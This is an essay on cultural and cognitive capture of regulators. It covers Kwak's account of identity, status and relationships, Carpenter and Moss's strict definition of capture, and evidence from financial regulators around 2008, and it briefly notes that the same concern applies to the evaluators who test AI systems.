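# Cultural and cognitive capture of regulators through shared identity and networks

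## What cultural capture means and where the idea came from

Cultural capture is the claim that regulators can come to favour the industry they oversee because they share its training, admire its people and belong to the same social networks, without anyone paying them or promising them anything. The idea got its present names during and after the 2008 financial crisis, when economists and lawyers wanted to know why so many capable officials had given the banks what they asked for. The same worry now applies to the public institutes and outside evaluators that test advanced AI systems, because they recruit from the same research community as the developers.

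### A rule written during a lawsuit

*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak 2014), the fullest statement of the idea, opens with a dispute over credit-card late fees. Citibank charged Barbara Smiley, a Californian, late fees on two cards. South Dakota, where Citibank had placed its card business, allowed such fees. Smiley argued that California did not, and in 1992 she sued on behalf of herself and other Californian cardholders. The National Bank Act of 1864 lets a national bank charge whatever interest its home state permits, and since 1978 the Supreme Court had applied this to customers in other states too. The case therefore depended on whether a late fee counted as "interest".

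While the suit was pending, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises national banks, proposed a rule in March 1995 that classed late fees as interest, and made it final in February 1996. The OCC also supported the bank before the Supreme Court, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States and the Comptroller of the Currency*. Twenty-five states and several consumer groups supported Smiley, while fifteen states and the American Bankers Association supported Citibank.

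In *Smiley v. Citibank (South Dakota), N. A.* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Smiley. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that it was "irrelevant" that litigation had prompted the agency's rule, and that judges should defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if the reading is reasonable, even if a better one exists. The Court abandoned this doctrine, known as *Chevron* deference, in 2024.

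The OCC wrote its rule in the middle of the lawsuit, the rule favoured a bank the agency supervised, and the bank won. That looks bad, but the timing is less damning than it appears. A California trial court had dismissed Smiley's suit before the OCC proposed the rule, and the state's highest court had upheld the dismissal, over two dissents, before the rule became final. Both courts therefore read the statute the bank's way without an OCC rule to defer to. New Jersey's Supreme Court read it the other way in a similar case, so the point was open to honest disagreement.

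Kwak dislikes the card industry's reliance on fees, but he accepts that the rule can also be defended on economic grounds. A bank that can set its own late fees can charge late payers for the risk they pose, while a bank that cannot must raise the interest rate for everybody. He also accepts that the OCC may simply have thought the rule reflected what the statute meant.

He is troubled by the pattern, and places the rule within a long campaign by the OCC to free national banks from state law. When the agency proposed two more such rules in 2003, it received over 2,700 comment letters. Excluding form letters, the vast majority opposed the proposals. The OCC changed some details but kept the core. Even so, a regulator could make a series of decisions that please an industry because of capture, conviction or a correct reading of the law, and it is impossible to tell which from the decisions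 alone.

### Regulatory capture, strong and weak

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, the volume that contains Kwak's chapter, argue that writers on the subject find capture far too easily. These writers usually look at who gained from a rule and infer that the winners arranged it. As the economist Roger Noll had pointed out, every regulation moves income from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners is nearly certain to find them.

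Their own definition is stricter. Regulatory capture is the consistent or repeated turning of regulation, in its text or in its application, away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, by the intent and action of the industry itself. Anyone who alleges it owes three pieces of evidence:

- an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn
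- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

*Smiley* alone falls well short of Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. It concerns one rule, while the definition requires a repeated pattern. The public interest was also in dispute, and the Court traced the rule to litigation, which does not show that a bank procured it. Carpenter and Moss admit that such a strict definition will cause them to miss some real cases, but they accept this because they think false alarms are currently more common than missed cases.

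Capture also comes in degrees. Under strong capture, industry influence does so much damage that the public would be better off with no regulation, or with the policy and the agency replaced entirely. Under weak capture, the influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public still gains on balance. The distinction depends on the harm done, not on motives, so an official who thinks only of pleasing the industry may still run a regime that does some net good. In the conclusion to the same volume, Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is far less common than weak. This matters for remedies because weak capture is a reason to repair an agency and gives little support for abolishing it.

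Most of the older literature concerns material capture, which works through money, jobs, budgets or other personal gain. In his 1971 essay, the founding text of the economic theory, George Stigler treated regulation as something an industry acquires, like any other useful asset. Bribery is the crudest means. An agency may also depend on fees from the firms it supervises, and so lose income when a firm moves to a laxer regulator. Firms can support legislators, who then press the agency through the committees that oversee it. An official may hope for a better-paid post in the industry through the revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it oversees. Firms can also threaten political or legal retaliation. In each case, somebody stands to gain or lose something, and an investigator can in principle find out what.

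### From the railroad view to cognitive capture

People suspected that something else was also at work long before the term "cultural capture" existed. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the older such a commission gets, the more inclined it will be to take "the business and railroad view of things". Olney did not mention bribes; he expected the change to come from time and familiarity. Carpenter and Moss see the letter as an early gesture towards cultural capture. Later writers often forgot their caution that it records the prediction of one man with a stake in the matter and is not evidence of how the commission behaved.

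Academic work on this idea came much later. Meidinger (1987), in *Regulatory Culture*, argued that scholars need some notion of culture to understand much of what regulators do. His "regulatory community" includes officials and industry staff who deal with one another for years and develop common habits of thought. Stigler treated the regulator as a seller and the firm as a buyer, whereas Meidinger treated both as members of one small society who care how the other members regard them. Such a society need not be corrupt or even favour the firms, since a shared culture could as easily teach managers to take safety seriously.

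In 1991, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite pointed to a more mundane motive, observing that officials want to avoid conflict at work. An inspector's conflicts are mostly with the firms she inspects, so she can avoid many of them by going easy on those firms. This motive is hard to classify as either material or cultural influence. Avoiding conflict benefits the inspector personally, but no firm has to offer her that benefit, and she can want it without sharing the industry's outlook.

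The crisis of 2007–2008 renewed scholarly interest in capture of every kind, according to the SSRC, an American council that organises social research. *Central banks and financial crises* (Buiter, 2008), presented at a Federal Reserve conference at Jackson Hole weeks before Lehman Brothers failed, gave the non-material version its best-known label, "cognitive regulatory capture". Buiter applied the term to the Federal Reserve itself. He meant that officials absorb the aims, interests and perception of reality of those they oversee "as if by osmosis", without being bought, blackmailed or bribed. In the standard economic account, an industry captures its regulator because it has a large stake in each decision and can organise, while members of the public each have a small stake and cannot. Buiter preferred an explanation from social psychology and the behaviour of small groups, but he did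 not work it out. The osmosis metaphor does not explain what passes from the industry to its regulators, or why the influence should run in only one direction.

Kwak's chapter collects partial answers from others. Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's Financial Services Authority, took up Buiter's phrase in a 2010 interview with the American commission investigating the crisis. He applied it to supervisors' tendency to solve problems together with a bank when they should have been enforcing existing rules. This shifts the emphasis from what officials believe to how they behave, and Turner's position gives it some weight. In the same year, Simon Johnson and Kwak's book *13 Bankers* described the belief that unfettered finance is good for society as a form of "cultural capital", an idea people adopt partly for the prestige it brings. Steven Davidoff, writing in the *New York Times*, used the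 term "social capture" and argued that officials may believe they are doing their best, but the people around them influence how they see the world.

"Deep capture" often appears in this list, although it is older than the crisis. Jon Hanson and David Yosifon introduced it in 2003, and Lawrence Baxter applied it to finance in 2011. It is also much broader than the rest, because Hanson and Yosifon thought powerful interests could shape the inner lives of people in general, including voters and consumers, not just officials.

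Kwak's term "cultural capture" means industry influence that works through a regulator's group identity, regard for status and personal relationships, rather than through payment or argument. He chose "cultural" because the influence depends on understandings that people share but seldom state, and "capture" because it can produce the same outcome as a bribe.

Buiter and Turner mean much the same thing by cognitive capture. Davidoff's social capture is the part of cultural capture that works through personal relationships, and cultural capital is the part that works through prestige. The most useful distinction is between cultural capture, which is a channel of influence, and cognitive capture, which is the set of beliefs an official holds as a result. Those beliefs can also form in other ways. An official who spent ten years reading only industry research might come to hold them without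 having any friends who are bankers.

### Telling it apart from bribery, data and ideology

Bribery is the easiest form of influence to distinguish from cultural capture. An official who takes a bribe knows it, but one under cultural influence may not realize that her judgement has been affected. The usual defences, such as disclosure forms and gift bans, are less useful here because they catch transactions, and cultural influence may not involve any. Kwak worries that the regulatory process could end up well protected against bribery but unprotected against anything subtler.

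Dependence on industry data is more closely related to cultural capture. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner uses "information capture" for a tactic in which firms bury an agency in complicated material, exploiting its duty under administrative law to consider every submission. An agency may also rely on firms for facts it cannot check. In both situations, officials might be thoroughly suspicious of the industry and still get the answer wrong. More staff and independent data would help them, but would help much less where officials have the facts and give too much credit to one side's interpretation.

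In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, a blog post announcing the chapter, Kwak recalled that the difficult part of writing it was separating cultural capture from "plain old ideology". Many officials believed in free markets long before they had any contact with bankers, and banks benefited when these officials acted on their views. Calling this capture would make the word mean little more than disagreement.

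The difference, if there is one, lies in how an official comes to hold the belief and how firmly. Suppose a bank's lawyer and a consumer advocate bring the same official the same argument with the same evidence. She is weighing the argument if she finds it equally persuasive from both, but if the lawyer persuades her more because he seems to her a sounder sort of person, the extra persuasion is cultural. Real officials almost never face such a clean comparison. Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody can prove that cultural capture decided a policy, because non-rational influences mostly reinforce beliefs that already have respectable arguments behind them. Laboratory experiments can separate the motives, but he doubts that anyone could do the same for actual regulatory decisions.

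That concession has raised the worry that the idea can explain any outcome and so can't be proved wrong. Kwak replies that a cause can be real even if it is hard to isolate, and that ignoring it is also a choice, one that leaves policy guarding only against self-interest. This seems a fair reason to keep looking for cultural capture, but it isn't evidence for any particular accusation.

Carpenter and Moss take cultural capture seriously. They think it is more likely to weaken rules than to create barriers against new competitors, because firms can unite more easily behind a call for lighter regulation than behind rules that help some of them and hurt others. But they hold it to the same three tests as any other kind of capture. A change in the intellectual climate that happens to suit the banks counts only if it harmed the public and the firms deliberately worked to bring it about. Kwak agrees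 that cultural capture is not always capture in this strict sense. An official may become more lenient towards a bank because her old colleagues work there, even though nobody at the bank planned it. That is real cultural influence, but it is regulatory capture only if the industry cultivated it and regulation repeatedly shifted in the industry's favour as a result.

### Four explanations for the same conduct

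There are four ways to explain or defend regulators who keep siding with the firms they oversee, and more than one may be right about the same agency. The cultural explanation is that officials who identify with industry people, look up to them or know them socially give their arguments too much credit. Sceptics reply that incentives are enough to explain this, since an official who hopes for a job in the industry will go easy on it whatever she feels about the people there. A more charitable view is that officials sincerely and reasonably agreed with the industry because the evidence and theory of the day pointed that way. Finally, some scholars think closeness helps. Reiss (2012) argues that industry can help regulators avoid harmful side effects, and that critics should stop calling names and work out when a close relationship does good.

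## How identity, status and relationships could change a regulator's judgement

Buiter likened the process to osmosis but left open how regulators absorb an industry's outlook. Kwak argues that regulators are more likely to adopt a position if the person advancing it seems to belong to their own group, has higher status than they do, or moves in their social circle. These factors should not matter to an official who cares only about her own gain, or to one who forms her views purely on the evidence.

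Identity, status and relationships often occur together. Kwak imagines an agency employee meeting a Wall Street bank's lawyer who went to the same law school, earns several times as much and sends her children to the same school as his. But each can also affect judgement on its own. An official may trust a stranger because they had the same training, or be in awe of a famous economist with whom she has nothing in common. She may dislike bankers as a class and still find it awkward to fine one she knows from her children's school.

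### Identity

Kwak borrows his account of identity from Akerlof and Kranton (2000), in *Economics and Identity*, who added a person's sense of self to the standard economic model of choice. They wrote it as two equations:

Uⱼ = Uⱼ(aⱼ, a₋ⱼ, Iⱼ)

Iⱼ = Iⱼ(aⱼ, a₋ⱼ; cⱼ, εⱼ, P)

The first describes the utility, or overall satisfaction, U of a person j. The second describes where her self-image comes from. The symbols mean:

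- aⱼ: what j does
- a₋ⱼ: what everybody else does
- Iⱼ: j's identity, or self-image
- cⱼ: the social categories in which j places herself and other people
- εⱼ: j's own given characteristics, which may be close to or far from the ideal for her category
- P: the prescriptions, meaning shared ideas of what members of each category should be like and how they should behave

The actions aⱼ and a₋ⱼ already cover everything in an ordinary economic model, such as pay and purchases. The new term is Iⱼ, the person's self-image. She gains utility when she acts as she thinks someone like her should, and loses it when she doesn't. Belonging to a high-status category may also improve her self-image. Akerlof and Kranton do not assume that she is aware of any of this.

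Two officials considering the late fees in *Smiley* might both hear the argument that classing such fees as interest will lower the overall cost of credit. Both want ordinary people to be better off, and neither makes any money from the decision. One sees herself as an economically sophisticated steward of efficient markets, and the other as a defender of the "little guy" against large corporations. Kwak expects the first to be more receptive to the argument, because agreeing fits her picture of herself.

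The equations are more a vocabulary than a directly testable theory. They leave the categories and prescriptions open, so they can fit almost any behaviour with a suitable choice of both. *Akerlof and Kranton on Identity in Economics* (2004) also criticised the decision to treat identity as one more input to a utility function. The framework is still useful here because Akerlof and Kranton observe that outsiders can change people's categories and prescriptions, and that some, such as advertisers, have an incentive to do so. An industry could therefore deliberately shape a regulator's sense of who she is, and Carpenter and Moss would need evidence that it had done so before they called the result capture.

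Much of the experimental evidence comes from "minimal group" experiments, in which researchers give people arbitrary labels, such as odd or even. Akerlof and Kranton report that subjects then give more rewards to people with their own label, even when the choices are anonymous and do not affect their own payoff. Subjects also think better of their own group. Kwak cites one such experiment, by Yan Chen and Sherry Xin Li, in which participants were also less likely to punish members of their own group.

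Real groups are harder to study because people usually choose them. Goette, Huffman and Meier (2006), in *The Impact of Group Membership on Cooperation and Norm Enforcement*, avoided this problem by studying new officers in the Swiss Army, which assigns them to platoons at random for a four-week training course. In the third week, 228 officers played games for money. In the first game, two officers each had 20 points and could keep them or pass them all to the other, which doubled the points. If both passed, each ended with 40. But an officer always earned more by keeping his points, whatever the other did.

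The officers knew only the other player's platoon. Sixty-nine percent passed the points when he came from their own platoon, compared with 50 percent when he came from another. That gap is large given that the platoons had existed for three weeks and would dissolve a week later.

The officers' expectations help to explain it. They expected 57 percent of their platoon-mates to pass the points, against 41 percent of outsiders. Once Goette and colleagues controlled for these expectations, platoon membership made little difference. The officers seem to have trusted their own platoon more, not just liked it more. However, they stated their expectations after playing, and some may have changed them to match what they had done. Kwak's argument also depends on extra trust. He thinks identification is unlikely to make a regulator consciously favour the banks, and more likely to affect how far she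 trusts what they tell her.

The second game supports his theory less well. In it, 112 of the officers watched a pair play and could give up some of their own points to fine a player who kept his. They fined selfish players from their own platoon just as hard as those from other platoons. In a follow-up, *The Impact of Social Ties on Group Interactions*, Goette, Huffman and Meier (2012) compared these results with those of another 230 officers, whom they had grouped only by the last digit of their social security numbers. Officers in these meaningless groups took about 1.5 fewer points, out of a possible 10, from a selfish player in their own group than from one in another group. Platoon members showed no such leniency, but they did fine a selfish player about 1.4 points more when his victim was from their own platoon.

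This counts against the simplest version of cultural capture, in which officials go easy on wrongdoers they know. It suggests a different version, in which officials still punish those wrongdoers but are less bothered by harm to outsiders. If supervisors behaved like the officers, one who felt at home among bankers would punish a banker harder for cheating another bank than for overcharging a cardholder she had never met. Nobody ran the experiment with regulators, so this is only an extrapolation, but this bias would be easy to miss if one looked only for favours to friends.

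Kwak points to the revolving door as a reason bank regulators might identify with bankers, even apart from its financial attractions. From 2009 to mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists. With so many people making the move, he argues, regulators and industry representatives are the same people at different points in their careers. Little countered this identification, because people rarely became bank regulators to protect consumers of financial products. No federal agency had that as its main task until Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010.

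He tells a story from the new bureau's early days, when some of its staff were visiting a large financial institution. An executive from another office introduced himself to a person he took for one of the visitors. The person, who worked for the bank's regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you." The story is weak evidence, since supervisors who sit in a bank's offices every day might say this merely to explain that they had not come with the visitors.

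### Status

Regulators are often sensible to defer to someone with relevant expertise, but deferring to someone because of their status is a problem when that status gives them no particular authority on the matter.

Ball and Eckel (1998), in *The Economic Value of Status*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and a second player accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Participants first took a trivia quiz, and the experimenters then named some of them "stars". Participants believed the stars were chosen by score, but the choice was effectively random. According to Kwak, stars received higher offers than the rest.

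There are more innocent explanations. People may have thought that good quiz players deserved more, or that they were prouder and more likely to refuse a low offer. In the second case, generosity to a star would be self-interest. Kwak replies that even then, a distinction earned in one area would be affecting behaviour in an unrelated one. In *Status in Markets*, Ball, Eckel and colleagues (2001) assigned status either by quiz score or at random. They set up a market in which supply and demand were compatible with many different prices, so non-economic factors could influence the price. High-status traders did better even when everyone could see that their status had been assigned at random.

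To explain why a regulator would adopt a bank's ideas, Kwak draws on the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White, who argued in 2001 that people copy and defer to prestigious people because it is a useful way to learn. People do this even on subjects where the prestige is irrelevant. In one society Henrich and Gil-White describe, great turtle hunters get to speak more than others on public affairs, and people listen to them, although skill at hunting turtles is no sign of political wisdom. Prestige has the most influence where people find it hard to learn for themselves.

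Kwak thinks people may copy a high-status person either because they treat that person's behaviour as something like an order or because they hope to gain some of the status themselves. The second reason is more interesting for regulators, because an official can adopt a banker's opinions more easily than she can match his income. Holding the up-to-date view of markets would make her seem sophisticated.

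Finance had a lot of status to offer before 2008. Bankers were rich, films and novels had made them glamorous, and at the peak 40 percent of the Princeton seniors who went straight into work joined the industry. Finance also had academic prestige. In Kwak's example, banks wanted to use their own statistical models to decide how much capital to hold against losses. The existing international rules treated every mortgage as exactly half as risky as every commercial loan, which everyone knew was wrong. The new models had little testing in practice, but famous economists supported them. A regulator who couldn't follow the mathematics had to choose between the existing rules and the new models.

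She was probably reasonable to side with the economists. Academic endorsement is some evidence that a theory is right, as Kwak accepts, and she had few other ways to judge. But she may have relied too much on that endorsement, and she might not have given an unfashionable critic the same hearing.

*Perceived relative social status and cognitive load influence acceptance of unfair offers* reports a later experiment with another version of the ultimatum game, in which some players had to decide under extra mental load. The load made them more willing to accept unfair offers from high-status proposers, but not from low-status ones. If the same is true of arguments, status would influence officials most when they are overloaded, and banking supervision overloads people. The parallel is loose, though, because a flawed risk model is harder to recognise than an unfair split.

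### Relationships

In November 2009 Steve Randy Waldman attended a US Treasury meeting for financial bloggers. He was flattered, and left with more sympathy for the officials than he had before. "In other words, I have been corrupted, a little," he wrote. Kwak, who attended a similar meeting a few months later, notes that cookies were the only material benefit.

The story illustrates that people care what others think of them, especially people they see regularly. This can put pressure on an official even without a job offer, admiration for the other person or a sense of belonging to the same group. Kwak expects the pressure to grow when the other person can see more of what the official does and when the two meet more often.

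Kwak's best evidence comes from a study of supermarket cashiers by the economists Alexandre Mas and Enrico Moretti. They found that a cashier's productivity depended on that of the cashiers directly behind her, who could watch her. The effect disappeared if her shifts had little overlap with theirs, so it is unlikely that cashiers were simply matching the pace of those around them. Kwak infers that a cashier cared about the opinion of people who could see her and whom she would see again.

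This field study observed people doing their ordinary jobs, so its setting is closer to a government office than any game played for points. But the pressure came from fellow workers, and it pushed people towards the standards of whoever was watching. By the same logic, a supervisor who sits among strict colleagues should become stricter. The study supports Kwak's claim that being observed changes behaviour, but it cannot show whose scrutiny a regulator feels.

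Supervisors of large banks could plausibly form ties with the bankers because their agencies usually station them in the bank's own offices, where they see the bankers every day and never see the customers. In a small town, these ties may predate the job. At the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling, one employee in Lake Charles, Louisiana, said that almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies on the same platforms they now inspected. They had grown up in the same towns, and some had been lifelong friends with the oil workers, so their ties had little to do with the industry's glamour.

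Those who write rules also have relationships, mostly with the people who come to see them. A coalition of hundreds of progressive organisations took an active part when Congress debated financial reform in 2009 and 2010. The coalition kept going after the work passed to the agencies, but it could not match the industry's presence. Early in 2011 Gary Gensler, chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American derivatives regulator, said that probably "90-plus percent" of the 475 meetings in the previous five months were with larger institutions or corporations.

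Gensler's figure was a rough estimate, and it measures access rather than influence. The headline of the *New York Times* article Kwak cites for the remark called Gensler a "gung-ho regulator", so hundreds of meetings with the industry had evidently not given him a reputation for softness. The meetings may have affected his staff more than him, or made the rules milder than they would otherwise have been, but the number of meetings doesn't show whether either happened.

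### From the laboratory to the agency

Some of the experiments provide much stronger evidence than others. The evidence that people favour their own group is fairly strong, because many researchers have found this with many kinds of group. In the Swiss comparison, however, the effect of a mere label on cooperation was only 10 percentage points, too small to rule out chance in a sample of that size. The platoon effect was 20 points. Goette, Huffman and colleagues (2010), in *Group Membership, Competition, and Altruistic versus Antisocial Punishment*, also reported a platoon effect among 525 Swiss officers, and it became stronger when platoons competed. This supports the earlier result but isn't an independent check, because much the same team did the work in the same army.

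The priming studies are the weak part of the case. Kwak cites a 1999 experiment by Margaret Shih and colleagues, in which Asian-American women took a mathematics test after subtle reminders of either their ethnicity or their sex. Their scores differed depending on the reminder, which Kwak takes as evidence that people can switch between identities without noticing. Two other teams repeated the experiment with larger samples in 2014. One found the effect only after excluding women who did not know the stereotypes involved, and the other did not find it. Kwak's argument depends little on unconscious switching, however, because a supervisor may know that she thinks of herself as a finance person and still not notice how this affects her judgement.

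A bigger difficulty is that hardly any of these experiments measured the kind of judgement the theory is about. Participants divided money, fined one another or scanned groceries, but none had to decide whether an argument about bank capital was true. They also had no legal duty to the public, no superior to review their decisions and no court that might overturn them. These safeguards may restrain an official's bias, though perhaps not much if her superiors share her outlook. The experiments make it likely that regulators, like most people, are open to such influences, but they don't show how large the effect on policy would be.

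Identity, status and relationships do not in themselves explain why industry should benefit. Kwak grants that relationships could in principle favour any side, since the same parties deal with an agency repeatedly. But in finance, he argues, the advantages happen to favour the banks. They employ regulators' former colleagues, have money and prestige, and can afford to send people to the agency every month for years. It is a familiar point that organised industries have an advantage over scattered consumers. Kwak extends it to friendship, because the side that can organise can also keep up regular contact with regulators.

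On this account, a different agency might favour a different group. People who join the Environmental Protection Agency often have strong views about protecting the environment, and in some policy areas large environmental groups are on a more equal footing with industry in dealing with the agency. Some critics say environmentalists have captured it. Kwak also cites two legal scholars, Nicholas Bagley and Richard Revesz, who think that agency staff care less about ideology than about their careers, good work and professional standards. If they are right, many officials may care most about the approval of their own profession.

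### When cultural capture should be strongest

Kwak lists five conditions that should make cultural capture a particularly important channel of influence:

- regulators and industry representatives are very similar people
- the industry has a notable social purpose with which regulators can identify
- the industry has high social, cultural or intellectual status
- regulators and industry people have many social connections
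- the issues are technically complex, and it is unclear who would share in the benefits of each policy

The first four conditions contribute to the three mechanisms, while complexity makes an official more dependent on all three. If she can't judge an argument on its merits, she has to rely on whether she trusts the person making it. Kwak doesn't say how many of the conditions must hold or which matters most, so the list is more useful for deciding where to look for capture than for predicting where it will occur.

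In a later interview with ProMarket, an online publication about business and regulation, he said he thought technology was a likely candidate, because people see it as the future and it is hard to understand. He did not think the same of coal mining. He also mentioned what could count as a sixth condition, the absence of a strong opponent. Technology companies that wanted net neutrality faced opposition from the telephone and cable companies. Subprime lending had no comparable opponent, and it seemed to be helping more people buy homes, a goal that both the Clinton and Bush administrations loved.

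The list also helps explain why regulators became so accommodating in one particular period, even though group loyalty and respect for the rich are as old as humanity. Kwak argues that the conditions changed. New financial products left regulators with little precedent to follow, and the growing complexity of finance made proposals harder to judge. Lobbying budgets had grown since the 1970s, and bankers' pay had risen far above officials' pay.

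He claims that cultural capture should grow when material capture becomes harder. An industry that could legally bribe its regulators would do so, since bribery is the simplest and surest method. As laws and public scrutiny close off bribery and similar methods, prestige and friendship become more valuable to the industry.

The argument is plausible, but Kwak offers no data for it, and another part of his chapter is in tension with it. He writes that most regulators probably do not see themselves as trading influence for gain. An official who believes that banks harm consumers will feel uncomfortable siding with them, even if it would help her career. But if she comes to believe that free markets are good for ordinary people, she can help the banks and herself with a clear conscience. Cultural and material capture work together in this case, so closing the revolving door might weaken both,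 by removing the career motive and leaving regulators with fewer friends in the industry.

Cultural capture also tends to last longer than capture by money. A regulator who acts for money will switch sides for a better offer, but more money won't change the mind of one who has absorbed an outlook. Kwak thinks she will also be hard to argue out of it, because she doesn't know where it came from. Cultural capture can still weaken if an industry loses its prestige. Kwak told ProMarket that he suspected it had declined somewhat since the crisis, as people grew more cynical about finance, and that the banks had gone back to "the old strategy" of buying political support.

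It is less clear whether anyone deliberately pursues cultural capture. In the chapter, Kwak treats it as a strategy available to interest groups and says we should not doubt that sophisticated ones use it, but in the interview he called it "an outcome more than a strategy". Sending lobbyists to hundreds of meetings would pass Carpenter and Moss's test of deliberate action, but having gone to the same university as the regulator would not.

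Kwak thinks cultural capture is "likely to have lent a helping hand" to deregulation, but he does not claim it was the main cause. Academic finance also seemed to justify free markets, well-funded think tanks promoted them, and presidents from Reagan onwards could appoint officials who already believed in them. Because all these forces favoured deregulation, we cannot tell from any single decision how much cultural capture contributed. Comparing officials is more promising. If Kwak is right, supervisors who identify more closely with a bank, or who have more friends there, should treat it more gently than colleagues with the same facts, career prospects and views about markets.

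## What the record of financial regulators around 2008 shows

Agencies rarely release the data needed to compare individual officials. Most of the evidence from the financial crisis is less systematic and comes from policy decisions, transcripts, leaked emails, secret recordings and the agencies' own post-mortems. Some of it is vivid, but much of it also has a more mundane explanation than capture.

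### Buiter's charges against the Federal Reserve

Buiter made his accusation at Jackson Hole in August 2008, to an audience that included many of the people he was accusing. He accepted that the Federal Reserve (the Fed) had done a good deal right in the first year of the crisis, especially in widening its emergency lending, but he objected to the terms of that lending and to the Fed's interest-rate policy.

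The Fed had cut its main interest rate by 3.25 percentage points since August 2007, which Buiter thought was too much. He singled out a cut of 0.75 points in January 2008, which the Fed decided at an unscheduled meeting on a day when American stock markets were closed. As far as he could see, the only news was a fall in European share prices and a fear that it would spread. The fall may even have been a false alarm, since the French bank Société Générale had just discovered a rogue trader's positions and may have been selling them off.

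In March 2008 the Fed also began lending to primary dealers, the securities firms that trade directly with it, through two new facilities. The dealers had to pledge assets as security, many of which no longer had a reliable market price. The Fed let each dealer's own clearing bank value them and accepted the figure, less its usual safety margin. Buiter thought this invited dealers and their clearing banks to pass off bad assets as good ones.

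Bear Stearns, an investment bank, nearly collapsed that month. The Fed lent $29 billion against $30 billion of Bear's worst assets to help JPMorgan Chase take over the bank. JPMorgan would absorb only the first $1 billion of any losses, and Bear's shareholders still received $10 a share. Buiter would have bought such securities, or lent against them, at a punitively low price. That would have stopped a collapse in the market whether or not Bear survived.

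The Fed also cut the penalty rate on its emergency loans to banks from one percentage point above its main rate to a quarter of a point above. Buiter thought that no bank's survival depended on the saving and that it was therefore a gift from taxpayers to bank shareholders.

He argued that in each case the Fed had a clearly better option at the time but chose one that suited Wall Street, because it "listens to Wall Street and believes what it hears". In his account, banks had exaggerated how badly the economy would suffer as they reduced their debts, and officials had believed them. He then qualified this, saying that the Fed at least acted as if it believed what Wall Street told it.

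Buiter was inferring what officials believed from what they decided, which he admitted is difficult with interest rates. Falling share prices make people poorer and can signal trouble ahead, so a central bank that cares only about the wider economy will also cut rates when markets fall. He judged that the Fed, under both Alan Greenspan and his successor Ben Bernanke, had cut rates by more than these effects could justify, but he did not offer a measurement.

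His paper also contains other explanations for the same decisions. He accused the Fed of six technical errors, such as overestimating how much house prices affect spending, which any economist could make without contact with bankers. He also thought the Fed feared political interference.

Buiter came closest to testing the capture explanation when he compared the Fed with the European Central Bank (ECB). The ECB did not supervise banks, so he expected it to be less prone to capture, and he found it much less responsive to the banks' pleading. However, he also suspected the ECB of accepting Spanish mortgage assets at generous prices. Participants in these deals had told him that it never valued the mortgages at less than 95 cents on the euro, although the Spanish property market was in severe trouble. If he was right, a central bank at some distance from the banks had given them a similar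 benefit, and capture is not needed to explain why the Fed did so.

### Blinder's reply

Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Fed, had the job of responding to Buiter. By Blinder's summary, Buiter had accused the Fed of being both too soft-hearted and extremely muddled in its thinking. Blinder granted that Buiter had a valid point about central banks needing independence from the markets, but he thought the Fed had performed pretty well under the circumstances.

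Blinder also told a long version of the story of the Dutch boy who puts his finger in the dike. His point, according to Naked Capitalism's *Buiter Provokes Wrath at Jackson Hole* (2008), was that Buiter would rather let the dike burst than encourage recklessness by plugging it. Frederic Mishkin, a Fed governor, said that research on monetary policy supported acting more aggressively in such conditions. A speaker in the Kansas City Fed's *General Discussion* (2008) cited Japan, where the end of a credit boom had led to a downturn that was very hard to escape.

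These replies defend the decisions but barely address the motives behind them. They are still relevant because capture, for Carpenter and Moss, requires a shift away from the public interest, so a rate cut that helped the public would not count, however much the banks wanted it. Naked Capitalism, a blog firmly on Buiter's side, accepted that the Fed might be too close to Wall Street and still have made the right choices.

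Events supported Blinder's view on interest rates. Lehman Brothers failed about three weeks later, the Fed had cut its rate almost to zero by the end of the year, and consumer prices fell in 2009, although Buiter had worried about inflation. In Equitable Growth's *Reading the Federal Reserve’s 2008 Meeting Transcripts*, the economist Brad DeLong thought that only five people in the Fed's meetings that year had broadly understood the situation. This suggests that most of the committee was too relaxed, rather than panicking as Buiter had claimed.

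The complaints about collateral and Bear Stearns are stronger. The Fed could have cut rates just as fast and still valued the dealers' assets itself. Blinder later said in INET's *Looking Back and Looking Ahead 15 Years After the Lehman Collapse* that the Fed had done "almost everything right" after Lehman, but stressed that he did not mean before.

### What Fed officials discussed before the crash

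Buiter wrote about the Fed's response to the crisis, but the Fed's critics also want to know why it did so little beforehand. The Fed publishes full transcripts of its rate-setting committee's meetings after five years, so researchers can read what officials said to one another when they did not expect the public to read it soon.

Golub, Kaya and Reay (2015), in *What Were They Thinking?*, counted how often certain words came up at the committee's meetings between 2003 and 2007. Members usually mentioned inflation and related terms hundreds of times in a meeting but rarely mentioned subprime mortgages or the new credit derivatives until 2007, even though outsiders such as the economist Raghuram Rajan had publicly warned about financial risk in 2005.

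The fullest discussion of housing took place in June 2005, and the participants don't seem to have all shared the bankers' view. One staff economist warned that houses might be overvalued by as much as 20 percent, while another argued that rising home values had made mortgages safer. William Poole, head of the St. Louis Fed, suggested "just for the hell of it" that property prices were too low. Jack Guynn of the Atlanta Fed reported that his supervisors thought the Florida market was "an accident waiting to happen".

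Susan Bies, a Fed governor, noted that adjustable-rate loans had risen from 16 to 50 percent of new mortgages in a year. She asked where market discipline would come from if lenders could sell the risk to someone else. It was one of the hardest questions of the day, and it came from a former senior executive at a Tennessee bank, who should have identified with bankers if cultural capture works through shared background.

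Golub and his co-authors considered capture, Greenspan's free-market ideology, unrealistic economic models and institutional routine as explanations for the Fed's lack of concern. They found no evidence for capture and thought the other three all contributed, with routine playing a crucial part. Officials knew about the risks, but the Fed's policy committee existed to set interest rates and habitually returned to discussing inflation.

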